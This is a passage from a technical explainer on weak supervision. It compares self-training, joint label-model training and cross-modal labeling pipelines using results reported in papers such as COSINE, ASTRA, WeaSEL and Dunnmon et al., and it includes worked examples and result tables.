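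The method depends on making the model's predictions more extreme before training on them. Each label changes the model only to the extent that it differs from the prediction, so training on the model's own unaltered probabilities would have no effect. Rounding a prediction of 0.9 up to a label of 1 creates a difference of 0.1, which pushes the model toward greater confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

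In *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022) added plain self-training to language models they had already fine-tuned on weak labels. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on AGNews, 4.5 on IMDb, 5.4 on Yelp, 7.0 on TREC question types, and about 2 on news topics in Yorùbá and Hausa. On two named-entity recognition datasets, F1 barely changed on CoNLL-03 and fell by 4.1 points on OntoNotes. The self-training used no clean labels, but the team used a clean validation set to choose the starting model and the settings.

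### COSINE

*Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2020) introduced COSINE, which adds several safeguards to self-training. COSINE first fine-tunes RoBERTa on the covered examples and stops very early, before the model has fitted many of the rules' mistakes. It then relabels all examples, covered and uncovered, at regular intervals.

COSINE creates each new label by sharpening the model's prediction. It squares the probability of each class, corrects for how common the class is, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two equally common classes, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99, and 0.6 becomes 0.69.

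Each label then counts in proportion to a confidence weight, which is 1 minus the ratio of the label's entropy (a measure of uncertainty) to the highest possible entropy. The weight is 0.90 for the first example and 0.11 for the second. On IMDb, Yu and colleagues trained only on examples with a weight of at least 0.7, which corresponds to a prediction of about 0.81 or more. A separate penalty on very confident predictions counteracts the sharpening.

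The contrastive regularization pulls the model's internal representations of two texts together if they have the same label and pushes them apart, up to a fixed distance, if their labels differ. This makes the classes easier to separate, but it also moves a text with a wrong label toward the wrong group.

COSINE doesn't train on clean labels, but choosing its settings well usually requires them, as with other ways of fine-tuning a language model on weak labels. Yu and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each dataset, including a stopping time between 10 and 2,000 steps for the first stage. On IMDb, the model began to overfit after 240 steps.

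The reported gains also depend heavily on the baseline. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same label model (majority vote) and gave the plain end model as large a tuning budget as COSINE. The table shows percent accuracy with RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Plain, Yu and colleagues | COSINE, Yu and colleagues | Plain, Li and colleagues | COSINE, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 72.6 | 90.5 | 85.9 | 88.4 |
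| Yelp | 74.9 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| AGNews | 82.3 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| TREC | 62.3 | 82.6 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| ChemProt | 44.8 | 54.4 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

The average gain over these five datasets shrinks from 14.8 points to 2.7. On ChemProt, the well-tuned plain model scores higher than COSINE did in the original paper.

The uncovered examples also cannot explain all of COSINE's gain. Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 20 points on TREC, where the rules cover 95% of the questions. Most of that improvement probably came from better labels for the covered questions.

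### ASTRA

After its first stage, COSINE no longer uses the labeling functions' votes. ASTRA, the method that Karamanolakis and colleagues proposed, keeps them throughout training. Its student is an ordinary end model. Its teacher is a label model that weighs the votes separately for each example and treats the student's prediction as one more vote. The training loop has these steps:

1. Train the student on a small set of clean labels.
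2. Train the teacher to weigh the labeling functions and the student, using the clean labels and the unlabeled examples.
3. Have the teacher label every unlabeled example, including those that no function covers.
4. Train the student on the clean labels and the teacher's labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the results stop changing.

The teacher's label for an example is

q = (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + aₛp + aᵤu) / (m + 1),

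where m is the number of functions that vote on the example, vⱼ is the vote of function j, p is the student's prediction and u is an even split over all classes. The weights aⱼ and aₛ lie between 0 and 1. Whatever weight the teacher withholds from the votes and the student goes to the even split, so aᵤ = m + 1 − Σⱼaⱼ − aₛ.

One TREC question asks what President Lyndon Johnson's reform program was called. The correct type is "entity", but of the four labeling functions that vote, two choose "human", one chooses "entity" and one chooses "description". The teacher gives a weight of 1 to the "entity" vote, to one of the "human" votes and to the student, which also predicts "entity". The other two votes get a weight of 0. The remaining weight of 2 is divided evenly among the six types. If the student is certain, "entity" receives (2 + 2/6)/5 = 0.47 and "human" receives (1 + 2/6)/5 = 0.27, so the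 teacher corrects the majority vote.

On an uncovered example, the student is the only source, and the label is aₛp + (1 − aₛ)u. With two classes, if p is 0.9 and aₛ is 0.6, the label is 0.74. Part of the teacher's training objective rewards confident labels on unlabeled examples, and the label is most confident when aₛ is 1. In the uncovered example that the paper shows, aₛ is 1, so the teacher returned the student's prediction unchanged. The rules can improve such labels only indirectly, through what the student learned from covered examples.

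ASTRA needs clean labels for training, between 68 and 100 on five of the datasets and 1,842 on MIT-R. The table compares it with three alternatives that use the same clean labels. The standard pipeline trains on Snorkel's weak labels and then fine-tunes on the clean ones. Scores are accuracy for TREC, YouTube and Census (an income-prediction task) and F1 for the others.

| Dataset | Coverage | Clean labels only | Self-training without rules | Standard pipeline | ASTRA |
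|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 95% | 66.5 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 80.3 |
| Text-message spam | 40% | 93.3 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| YouTube spam | 87% | 91.0 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Census | 100% | 75.8 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| MIT-R | 14% | 74.7 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Married couples | 25% | 47.9 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 62.3 |

ASTRA beats the standard pipeline by 6.0 points on average, but its gains aren't consistently larger where the rules cover fewer examples. It gains 4 points on Census, where the rules cover every example, and only 1.3 on MIT-R, where they cover the least. Weighting the rules' votes separately for each example must therefore account for part of the improvement.

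When Karamanolakis and colleagues removed the student's vote from the teacher, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 85.3%. This drop doesn't isolate the value of uncovered examples either, since the student also votes on covered ones. Better evidence comes from the YouTube dataset, where ASTRA's lead over the standard pipeline grew to 19% with only one of the ten rules.

### Spreading votes to similar examples

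*Label Augmentation with Reinforced Labeling for Weak Supervision* (Solmaz, Cirillo and colleagues, 2022) fills in some of the abstentions before the label model runs, rather than using labels from the end model. For each example on which a labeling function abstained, the method finds nearby examples on which the same function voted. It combines those votes, giving closer examples more weight and letting votes for opposing labels offset each other. If the net result exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the abstention with a vote for the favored label.

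Suppose each neighbor's pull is 1 divided by its distance, and the threshold is 2. Two positive neighbors at distances 0.5 and 1 have a combined pull of 2 + 1 = 3, and a negative neighbor at distance 2 pulls the other way with 0.5. The net pull of 2.5 exceeds the threshold, so the function now votes positive. The label model then combines the votes in the fuller matrix as usual.

With three to six labeling functions per task, this raised the end model's F1 from 65 to 72 on red wine quality, from 44 to 78 on white wine quality, from 8 to 42 on predicting rain, and from 3 to 64 on YouTube spam. These gains are less impressive than they look. An F1 of 3 means the baseline found almost no spam, while the plain pipelines in the other studies, with ten functions and stronger end models, classified over 90% of the comments correctly. For white wine, about 65% of the test wines are good, judging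 by the reported scores, so calling every wine good would give an F1 of about 79, slightly more than the method achieved.

The method doesn't train on clean labels, but Solmaz and colleagues set its thresholds by hand for these results. When they varied the number of labeling functions, heavy spreading helped with about five to eight functions but could lower F1 with more, because the additional votes were too noisy. The method also needs a distance measure that reflects the task. For example, two sentences about the same chemical and disease may be close in most embeddings even if one reports harm and the other finds none.

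### When unlabeled examples help at all

Semi-supervised methods train on labeled and unlabeled examples together. Most assume that labels are missing at random. When that assumption fails, they can do worse than ordinary training on the labeled examples alone, according to *Weakly Supervised Learning Creates a Fusion of Modeling Cultures* (2021). Labeling functions violate the assumption because whether they abstain depends on what the example contains.

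Li and colleagues tested how much unlabeled examples help an end model that already uses two simpler techniques. One discards doubtful weak labels, and the other replaces the labels of covered examples with the end model's own predictions during training. The last column of the table shows the scores when the model also gets semi-supervised training on the uncovered examples and on those whose labels the first technique discarded. Scores are RoBERTa's accuracy, except on married couples, where they are its F1.

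| Dataset | Coverage | Plain end model | Discarding and relabeling | With unlabeled examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.6% | 87.4 | 90.5 | 90.7 |
| Yelp | 82.8% | 92.5 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| YouTube spam | 87.7% | 94.8 | 95.2 | 94.9 |
| AGNews | 69.1% | 86.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| TREC | 95.1% | 64.6 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| ChemProt | 85.6% | 57.2 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| Married couples | 25.8% | 21.5 | 23.6 | 53.1 |

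On the first six datasets, discarding and relabeling achieved 90% of the average gain without any unlabeled examples. Unlabeled examples could add little more, because even with clean labels, leaving out the uncovered examples lowered performance by less than 2.5 points. They mattered more for a smaller end model, a simple network on top of fixed features. With that model, discarding and relabeling achieved only 68% of the gain.

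On Married couples, the only dataset with low coverage, the best method for using the unlabeled examples more than doubled F1. It fed the end model's predictions back to the label model as an extra labeling function, an idea taken from ASTRA but used here without clean training labels. The other semi-supervised methods scored between 28.6 and 43.7, compared with 33.2 for the best method that didn't use unlabeled examples.

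To check that coverage was the reason, Li and colleagues varied the number of labeling functions on ten datasets. On seven, the covered examples became a poor training set as coverage fell, even with clean labels, and semi-supervised training consistently beat relabeling at low coverage, by up to 16 points. On three tabular datasets, it needed at most 20 functions to match the plain pipeline with 40. On IMDb, Yelp and AGNews, where the skew did little harm, it brought no clear benefit at any coverage. Li and colleagues recommend trying semi-supervised training when coverage is below about 35%.

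So the skewed abstentions did not ruin semi-supervised training, though the theory might suggest they would. But for every result, the team used clean validation labels to pick the best variant and settings, which would have screened out the versions that did harm. They also used clean labels to select the most accurate labeling functions for the low-coverage tests. A team without clean labels has less reason to expect the same gains.

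Low coverage is becoming less common on ordinary text tasks. The functions that Lam and colleagues generated with a language model in 2026 covered all but about 1% of the examples. Tasks with many classes are harder to cover with handwritten functions. Li and colleagues wrote 218 keyword functions to sort banking questions into 77 types, and these covered only 54.5% of the questions.

### How a confident mistake feeds back

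Sentence 4 in the toy matrix, "None of the patients taking G developed H", has a wrong weak label of true. Suppose the training set contains ten sentences with "none of the patients", all labeled true, and every labeling function abstains on another 40. After the first round, the end model gives each of those 40 a 0.85 probability of being true. With a threshold of 0.8, they all join the training set as true, and the model trains on 50 wrong labels of this kind instead of ten.

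Sharpening makes the error worse. Under COSINE's formula, a prediction of 0.85 becomes a label of 0.97, and if the model fits that label, the next one is 0.999, all without any new evidence. On a covered sentence, another labeling function might have voted false, but no function votes on these sentences. If the model classifies some negated sentences correctly but with only 60% confidence, the threshold excludes them, even though they could have corrected the error.

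The average accuracy of the new labels can hide the problem. If the round adds 400 predictions and 360 are correct, the new labels are 90% accurate, which may be better than the original weak labels.

Something similar may explain the loss on OntoNotes, where plain self-training lowered F1 from 68.3 to 64.1 and COSINE lowered it to 64.6. Zhu and colleagues found that on harder datasets, COSINE's predictions were often wrong even above a high confidence threshold, because the starting model had already learned to repeat the rules' mistakes with high confidence.

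The most direct check is to hand-label a sample of the confident predictions on uncovered examples. If their average confidence is 95%, about five in 100 should be wrong, and 20 errors in 100 would be a clear reason to stop. It also helps to look at what the errors have in common. In the invented case, a random sample of 100 from the 400 new labels would contain about ten errors, all with the same phrase. The check needs repeating after each round, with a separate sample for each predicted class if some classes are rare.

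A clean validation set can reveal the problem too. When Yu and colleagues removed the confidence weighting from COSINE, accuracy on TREC rose and then dropped quickly. Such a drop might not show up on a validation set that contains only covered examples if the errors are mostly on uncovered ones.

A team without clean labels can still track the share of uncovered examples that the model assigns to each class. If one class's share keeps growing from round to round, that is a warning sign, but not proof of an error. On MIT-R, COSINE's first stage wrongly tagged many words as amenities, and later rounds corrected many of those mistakes.

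Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Meta Self-Refinement, uses clean validation labels to correct the model that supplies the training labels. At each step, a copy of the student trains briefly on the teacher's labels, and the teacher is then adjusted in the direction that would have lowered the copy's loss on the clean examples. A confident mistake can therefore lose influence if it makes the student worse on those examples. F1 on OntoNotes rose to 74.6 instead of falling, and accuracy on TREC reached 94.8%, compared with 82.6% for COSINE. The method still worked well with only 100 validation examples, but it can correct only the kinds of mistakes that those examples expose.

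## Training the label model and the end model together

The two-stage pipeline fits the label model to the votes alone and never revises it. In sentence 3 of the toy matrix, "E causes F to recede", `lf_causes` votes true and `lf_ctd_treats` votes false. The label model gives this sentence a 0.25 probability of being true. It must give the same probability to "E causes F in most patients", which is true but has the same votes. An end model might learn from other sentences that "to recede" reverses the meaning, but the labels are fixed before it is trained.

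Joint methods train the label model and the end model at once, so that the text can affect how much each vote counts. ASTRA, the self-training method described earlier, also does this, using clean training labels. Joint methods did well in the papers that introduced them, but they did worse than the two-stage pipeline in most tests by other researchers.

### Weighting each vote by the text

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, replaced the label model with a neural network, the encoder. Their method, WeaSEL, needs no clean labels in its training objective. The encoder takes an example's features and votes and gives each labeling function a positive weight. With m functions, the weights add up to √m. If s₁ is the total weight of the functions that vote true and s₀ the total for false, the weak label is

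p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₀)).

For the toy matrix's three functions, the weights add up to 1.73. Equal weights give sentence 3 a label of 0.5 because the two votes cancel. If the encoder puts 80% of the weight on `lf_ctd_treats` and 10% on each of the others, the label falls to 0.23. For "E causes F in most patients", the encoder could put the 80% on `lf_causes` instead, which would give a label of 0.77.

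The end model trains on p with the usual noise-aware loss, and the encoder trains on the end model's prediction q in the same way:

- End model: −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), with p held fixed.
- Encoder: −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with q held fixed.

Each network thus treats the other's output as a fixed label. When Rühling Cachay and colleagues instead let both outputs in each loss adjust at once, F1 fell by 6 to 7 points on all four datasets they tried.

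Only the labeling functions' votes connect this objective to the correct answers. The encoder can only choose how much weight each vote gets. If it could choose labels directly, both networks could label everything positive and agree perfectly. The weights are roughly equal before training, so training starts near majority vote. When the team allowed negative weights, F1 on IMDb movie reviews fell from 82.1 to 67.0, about the score from labeling every review positive.

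An earlier method, which the WRENCH benchmark lists as Denoise, weights the votes with an attention network. Ren, Li and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification* with a restaurant review that contains "pleased", "friendly" and "awful". Two rules vote positive and one votes negative, so majority vote wrongly labels the review positive. The attention network scores the positive rules 0.107 each and the negative rule 0.248, just enough to reverse the result.

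Denoise minimizes c₁ℓ₁ + c₂ℓ₂ + c₃ℓ₃, where the coefficients sum to 1. ℓ₁ fits the attention network to the current weighted-vote labels, and ℓ₂ fits the classifier to the same labels. ℓ₃ keeps the classifier's predictions on uncovered examples close to a running average of its earlier predictions.

The coupling is looser than in WeaSEL. In the published equations, the training labels use each rule's average score over all the documents it covers, so a rule again has one weight for the whole dataset. The text influences these weights, but the classifier's predictions never enter the attention network's loss, so what the classifier learns from the text doesn't affect them.

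### Learning where a rule applies

Some rules are reliable only on examples like the one that inspired them. A person who reads "I highly recommend this modest priced cellular phone" might write a rule that labels any review containing "highly recommend" as positive. That rule mislabels "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service." *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) proposed keeping the original example, called the exemplar, with the rule and learning where the rule stops working.

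Their method trains a second network to estimate the probability g that a rule applies correctly to an example. If the classifier gives the rule's label a probability of q, the penalty for that rule on an unlabeled example is

−ln(1 − g(1 − q)).

The penalty is large only when the rule's weight, g, is high and the classifier's probability for the rule's label, q, is low. At g = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. Raising q to 0.9 or lowering g to 0.1 reduces it to 0.09. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by changing the classifier's prediction or by giving the rule less weight.

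Clean labels keep the model from withdrawing every rule everywhere, which would remove the penalty entirely. The objective trains the classifier on these labels and also pushes g toward 1 on a rule's exemplars and toward 0 on labeled examples that the rule gets wrong. On the TREC questions, suppressing votes with low g raised the rules' precision from 64% to 98%. Removing the exemplar term from the objective changed scores on four datasets by only −0.7 to +0.3 points.

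### Skipping the combined label

In *Losses over Labels*, Sam and Kolter (2022) give each labeling function its own loss and average the losses of the functions that vote, instead of combining the votes into a label. With the logarithmic loss, this averaging by itself is equivalent to training on a soft majority-vote label. For example, if two functions vote true, one votes false, and the end model assigns probability q to true, the average loss is −⅔ ln q − ⅓ ln(1 − q), which is also the loss for a soft label of ⅔.

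The method differs in adding a penalty based on the rules' contents. If a rule checks for "horrible", the loss increases unless the word's presence raises the end model's score for the negative class by at least a set amount. Dong and colleagues do the opposite and delete the keywords. The keywords are probably most useful when there is too little text to learn other cues. With 100 unlabeled training examples, Sam and Kolter's method beat every alternative they tried on all five datasets. On AGNews it reached 63.2%, compared with 54.7% for the best two-stage pipeline.

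### Comparisons that use the same end model

Rühling Cachay and colleagues compared WeaSEL with two-stage pipelines that train the same end model, a small neural network. The table shows F1 scores. The last pipeline column gives the best score among four label models, including majority vote and Snorkel.

| Dataset (labeling functions) | Majority vote | Snorkel | Best two-stage | WeaSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
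| Married couples (9) | 40.7 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Professor or teacher (99) | 85.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| IMDb (136) | 80.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| IMDb (12) | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Amazon reviews (175) | 84.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.6 |

WeaSEL scored highest in four of the five comparisons and lost narrowly on IMDb with 136 labeling functions. The paper's headline gain, 6.1 points on Amazon, is over Snorkel. Majority vote did better than Snorkel there, and WeaSEL beat majority vote by 2.4 points. Training the encoder seems to help, since leaving it at its random starting weights lowered F1 by 2.3 to 5.6 points. All the methods used between 250 and 2,811 clean labels for tuning and early stopping.

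Sam and Kolter tested WeaSEL on other datasets, using word counts as features. They were promoting a competing method, but the two-stage results come from the same experiment as the WeaSEL results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best two-stage | WeaSEL | Losses over Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 82.3 | 82.7 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| ChemProt | 51.4 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
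| IMDb | 80.8 | 82.1 | 75.2 | 81.8 |
| Yelp | 77.1 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| YouTube spam | 92.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.2 |

Here WeaSEL trails the best two-stage pipeline on every dataset and majority vote on all but Yelp. Sam and Kolter's own method wins on three datasets, narrowly loses on IMDb and comes last on Yelp. Their method has two extra settings to tune, and the benchmark sets aside clean validation labels for about 10% of the data.

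The results for Denoise conflict even more. Ren et al. and Zhang et al. both compared it with a small network trained on BERT features and majority-vote labels. The table gives percent accuracy on the four datasets for which both report it.

| Dataset | Two-stage, Ren and colleagues | Denoise, Ren and colleagues | Two-stage, Zhang and colleagues | Denoise, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
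| YouTube spam | 77.0 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 76.6 |
| IMDb | 72.5 | 82.9 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Yelp | 81.5 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 71.6 |
| AGNews | 75.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 83.5 |

Denoise averages 65.8 across the 14 classification datasets in WRENCH, compared with 70.2 for the two-stage pipeline, and scores lower than the pipeline on 11 of them. However, it has the benchmark's best result on one dataset, where the task is to find commercials in video.

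The results may conflict partly because Ren and colleagues scored a version that chooses by confidence between the classifier and the rules' votes at test time, while Zhang and colleagues scored only the trained classifier. Ren and colleagues also tuned their method on clean labels for 10% of the data, or 12,000 labels on AGNews. Their YouTube test set had only about 100 comments.

With BERT, Consensus Network, WRENCH's joint method for finding names in text, averages an F1 of 63.8 over eight datasets, compared with 65.6 for training on majority-vote labels. It scores higher on three of the eight.

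Awasthi and colleagues compared their method with the same classifier trained on both clean labels and Snorkel's weak labels. Their method scored 12.4 points higher on TREC but only 0.5 to 0.8 points higher on the other four datasets. On Census, it scored 1.2 points lower than a method that uses clean labels to reweight majority-vote labels. Awasthi and colleagues' method used 68 to 1,842 clean labels for training, depending on the dataset, and another 120 to 5,561 for validation. Its final predictions also use the rules' votes.

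The same paper shows that joint training is not enough by itself to improve results. On four of the five datasets, training the same two networks with a different objective, posterior regularization, did worse than training on the clean labels alone.

Ren and colleagues also tested the rule-exemplar method, but without the exemplar information it needs. It beat the two-stage pipeline on YouTube but did worse on the other four datasets, and its 51.1% on IMDb was barely better than guessing.

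### How both parts can agree on the wrong labels

Joint training rewards the label model and the end model for agreeing, and the labels they can most easily agree on may be wrong. Suppose a shop has two labeling functions for its reviews. One votes positive on reviews that contain "fast delivery". The other uses a sentiment tool and correctly votes negative on 50 reviews like "Fast delivery, but it broke within a week." With equal weights, WeaSEL would give these 50 reviews a label of 0.5.

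On many other reviews, only the delivery rule votes. The end model soon learns the phrase and predicts, say, 0.7 for the 50 reviews. The encoder then trains toward 0.7 by moving weight to the delivery rule. That raises the weak labels, which raise the predictions. This can continue until the rule has all the weight and both networks give 0.80, the highest value the formula allows with two functions. By then, each network's loss on these reviews has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49, and all 50 labels favor the wrong class.

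If both networks had settled on the sentiment tool, they would have given 0.20, and the loss would also have been 0.49. Since the two outcomes have the same loss on these reviews, the result depends on which function the end model learns to imitate first. A single phrase is easier to learn than the sentiment of a whole review. A two-stage label model could also favor the wrong function, but not because that function was easy for the end model to copy.

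Random errors are less of a problem. Rühling Cachay and colleagues combined one function that was always right with up to 2,000 copies of another whose labels were coin flips. WeaSEL's end model did as well as one trained on the true labels, while the two-stage pipelines did no better than chance. No feature of the text predicts a coin flip, so the end model could learn to predict only the correct function's labels.

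"End-to-End Weak Supervision" also reports a test with a bad function whose error was predictable: it labeled every review without the word "excellent" as negative. The test added as many as ten copies of this function to the 12 functions for IMDb. WeaSEL's score held steady, while the other methods' scores fell quickly. Joint training therefore doesn't always lead the model to learn a mistake that is easy to fit, at least when other functions cover most of the examples.

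On real data, WeaSEL collapsed only when the team trained it for too long, and they recommend stopping early using a clean validation set. When no such set is available, they suggest a setting that forces the encoder to spread its weight over several labeling functions. This can reduce the gain. In one test with an especially even spread, F1 on IMDb with 12 functions fell from 77.3 to 73.9, slightly below the two-stage pipeline.

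### When to keep the stages separate

Training the two models separately makes it easier to replace the end model. A team can store the weak labels and train any new classifier on them, whereas a joint method has to train both parts again and may produce different labels. Separate training also makes the labels easier to audit, because a reviewer can trace each label from a standard label model to the votes and one accuracy estimate per function. In WeaSEL, the functions' weights differ between examples and depend on an end model that was still training.

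Writing labeling functions takes many rounds of revision, and a joint method trains the end model in each round. Rühling Cachay and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest using a fast label model until the functions are good enough, then switching to WeaSEL. Training the two models separately is also safer when there are few unlabeled examples. With 100 unlabeled examples, WeaSEL reached 46.7% on AGNews, compared with 52.9% for majority vote.

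Estimates of the labeling functions' accuracies can help even when the functions' outputs aren't combined into a single label. In a test of telling raccoons from rats in photographs, Sam and Kolter's method reached 77.9% when every function's loss counted equally. Weighting the losses with Snorkel's estimates raised this to 96.4%, compared with 94.9% for the two-stage pipeline.

A joint method is most worth trying when the labeling functions' reliability clearly varies with the text and the team has plenty of unlabeled data and a clean validation set. The team should compare the joint method with the same end model trained on majority-vote labels, giving both the same tuning budget. If the labeling functions will be unavailable after deployment, the team should also evaluate the end model without their votes.

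## Labeling functions that see different inputs from the end model

In some projects, the labeling functions can't run once the end model is in use. Radiologists write a report after reading a chest X-ray, so a hospital's archive holds years of X-rays with matching reports. A rule can find the word "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) in a report far more easily than it can detect the condition in the pixels. A cross-modal pipeline therefore applies the labeling functions to the reports, combines their votes as usual, and trains an end model that sees only the X-rays. The model can then flag an urgent X-ray before anyone has read it.

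When the end model is used on a new X-ray, there is no report for the labeling functions to read. Every new X-ray is therefore an uncovered example, and the end model's whole value comes from coverage expansion. Outperforming labeling functions that can't label any of these X-rays means little. The fair comparison is with the same kind of model trained on hand labels, which measures how much accuracy is lost by using weak labels.

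Ratner and colleagues made this comparison on two of Snorkel's 2017 tasks. For Radiology, 18 labeling functions were applied to the text of 3,851 reports, and an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs was trained on the resulting labels. Its AUC (the chance of ranking an abnormal X-ray above a normal one) was 72.0, compared with 76.2 for hand labels. For Crowd, 102 crowd workers judged 505 tweets, and the end model was given only the text. It reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for hand labels, a gap of two tweets in a test set of 64. The Radiology result is somewhat firmer because it is based on 385 X-rays.

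### Four medical tasks at one hospital

Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*. For four tasks, they applied labeling rules to clinical reports and trained networks on the matching X-rays, CT scans or EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). For each task, they also had a full set of hand labels and a random tenth of that set.

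| Task | Labeling functions | Size of full training set | Result with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 20 | 50,000 | No significant difference from the full hand-labeled set |
| Abnormal knee X-rays | 18 | 30,000 | Several points better than the full hand-labeled set |
| Bleeding on head CT | 7 | 4,000 | No significant difference from the full hand-labeled set |
| Seizure onset on EEG | 11 | 30,000 | No significant difference from a tenth of the hand labels |

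On average, the weakly supervised models scored 1.75 AUC points below models trained on all the hand labels and 10.25 points above those trained on a tenth of them. Clinicians spent less than eight hours per task writing rules, plus the time to label a development set of about 200 reports. At the reading speed Dunnmon and colleagues assume, one person would need about 1,360 hours to label 50,000 chest X-rays.

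The hand labels were not always a high standard, though. For head CT, one annotator produced them by reading the reports, so both sets of labels came from the same text. The result shows that seven rules labeled the reports about as well as a person did, but it doesn't compare the rules with labels based on the scans themselves. Only 39 of the 340 scans set aside for tuning and testing showed bleeding. For knee X-rays, a radiologist recorded the training labels during routine work, while a radiologist with no time limit produced the test labels. Mistakes in the routine labels may explain why the weak labels did better.

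A report can also describe more than the end model sees at once. An EEG report covers a whole recording, but the network classified 12-second clips. To find the clips in which a seizure began, the team trained another small network on hand-labeled clips, so this pipeline needed clean labels for training as well as tuning. A knee report covers several X-rays, and the team gave each the report's label, even though some views may not show the problem.

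The rules for the two X-ray tasks abstained on many reports, so Dunnmon and colleagues trained an LSTM, an ordinary end model for text, on the report text and the label model's probabilities. They then used the LSTM to label every report and trained the image model on those labels. On chest X-rays, this raised the image model's AUC by about 4 points over training on the combined votes directly. On knee X-rays, it added 4 points over the label model's output. The team skipped this step for CT and EEG because the votes were already accurate and covered nearly all the examples.

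An earlier version of the paper, by Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019), had no text model. Its weakly supervised models scored 3.75 points below models trained on the full hand-labeled sets, compared with 1.75 points in the later version. The improvement suggests that a text model's gains over its rules can carry over to a second model with entirely different inputs.

A language model could now replace both the rules and the LSTM, much as prompted models label other kinds of text. It would probably misread reports less often, especially phrases like "no pneumothorax". But it couldn't correct for errors in the reports themselves or for findings that don't show on the X-ray.

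### Heart scans without reports

Fries, Varma and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences*, looked for hearts whose aortic valve has two flaps instead of three. Doctors often miss this condition, so medical records are a poor source of labels. The team instead wrote five rules based on measurements of the region of blood flow through the valve: its area, perimeter, elongation, brightness, and ratio of area to squared perimeter.

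These rules used only a few measurements from the scans, while the end model used the scan images themselves. The end model could in principle compute those measurements and reproduce the rules. The rules could also run on new patients, so they could have been compared directly with the end model. However, the paper scores the rules only individually and on single frames, where the best F1 was 27.7, and scores the end model on whole patients.

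| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 hand labels | 30.7 | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| 4,239 weak labels | 70.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |

The gain of 23.6 points rests on only three patients with the malformation, out of 90 in the test set. Across five training runs, the network had 15 chances to find a case with each set of labels, and its recall implies that it found nine with weak labels and eight with hand labels. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. The hand-labeled set was also a weak baseline, since it contained only six positive examples.

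The network appeared less precise in a larger check. Fries and colleagues ran it on 9,230 other patients, and it flagged 570 of them, or 6.2%, although the condition affects only 0.5–2% of people. A cardiologist reviewed 100 of the flagged scans and found the malformation in 28, a different valve problem in 47, and only artifacts in the other 25. Still, flagged patients had 1.8 times the risk of a major cardiac event, according to health records not used in training. The other valve problems may account for some of the added risk.

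### From text to images at Google

*Leveraging Organizational Resources to Adapt Models to New Data Modalities* (Suri, Chanda and colleagues, 2020) covers five classification tasks at Google. The company had between 18 and 26 million labeled text items for each task but needed models for images. Unlike X-rays and reports, the images and texts didn't come in pairs.

The team connected the labeled texts to the images through existing services that describe both, for example by topic or by the web page they link to. A program searched the labeled texts for descriptions that were more common among positive or negative examples, and each became a labeling function for images. For one task, these automatic rules scored 2.7 points higher in F1 than rules an expert wrote by hand in seven hours over two weeks. The team also added a method that spreads labels from texts to images with similar descriptions,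 because the rules alone missed many borderline cases.

The scores in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall. They are relative to the score of an image model trained on hand labels without the services' descriptions, which is set to 1. The last column gives the crossover point, the number of hand-labeled images at which ordinary supervised training matches the model in the previous column.

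| Task | Trained on labeled text | Trained on weakly labeled images | Trained on both | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.43 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 2.42 | 750,000 |

About seven million weakly labeled images were more useful than a larger number of correctly labeled texts on all five tasks. But the crossover points vary almost two-hundredfold, so success on one task is a poor guide to how many hand labels the method will save on the next. These crossover points also come from models that trained on the labeled texts too, so a team without millions of such labels should expect lower crossover points.

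In these experiments, the end model saw most of the descriptions that the rules used. For the first task, Suri and colleagues also tried reserving two of the four groups of descriptions for the rules, and the crossover point rose from 60,000 to 140,000 hand labels. The model trained on hand labels also lacked these descriptions, so the weak labels must have passed on some of the missing information, as they did in Google's earlier deployment with resources too slow for live use. Adding descriptions to the end model's inputs usually raised its score, so this result doesn't mean that hiding inputs makes an end model more accurate.

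### Why the image model can't copy the rule

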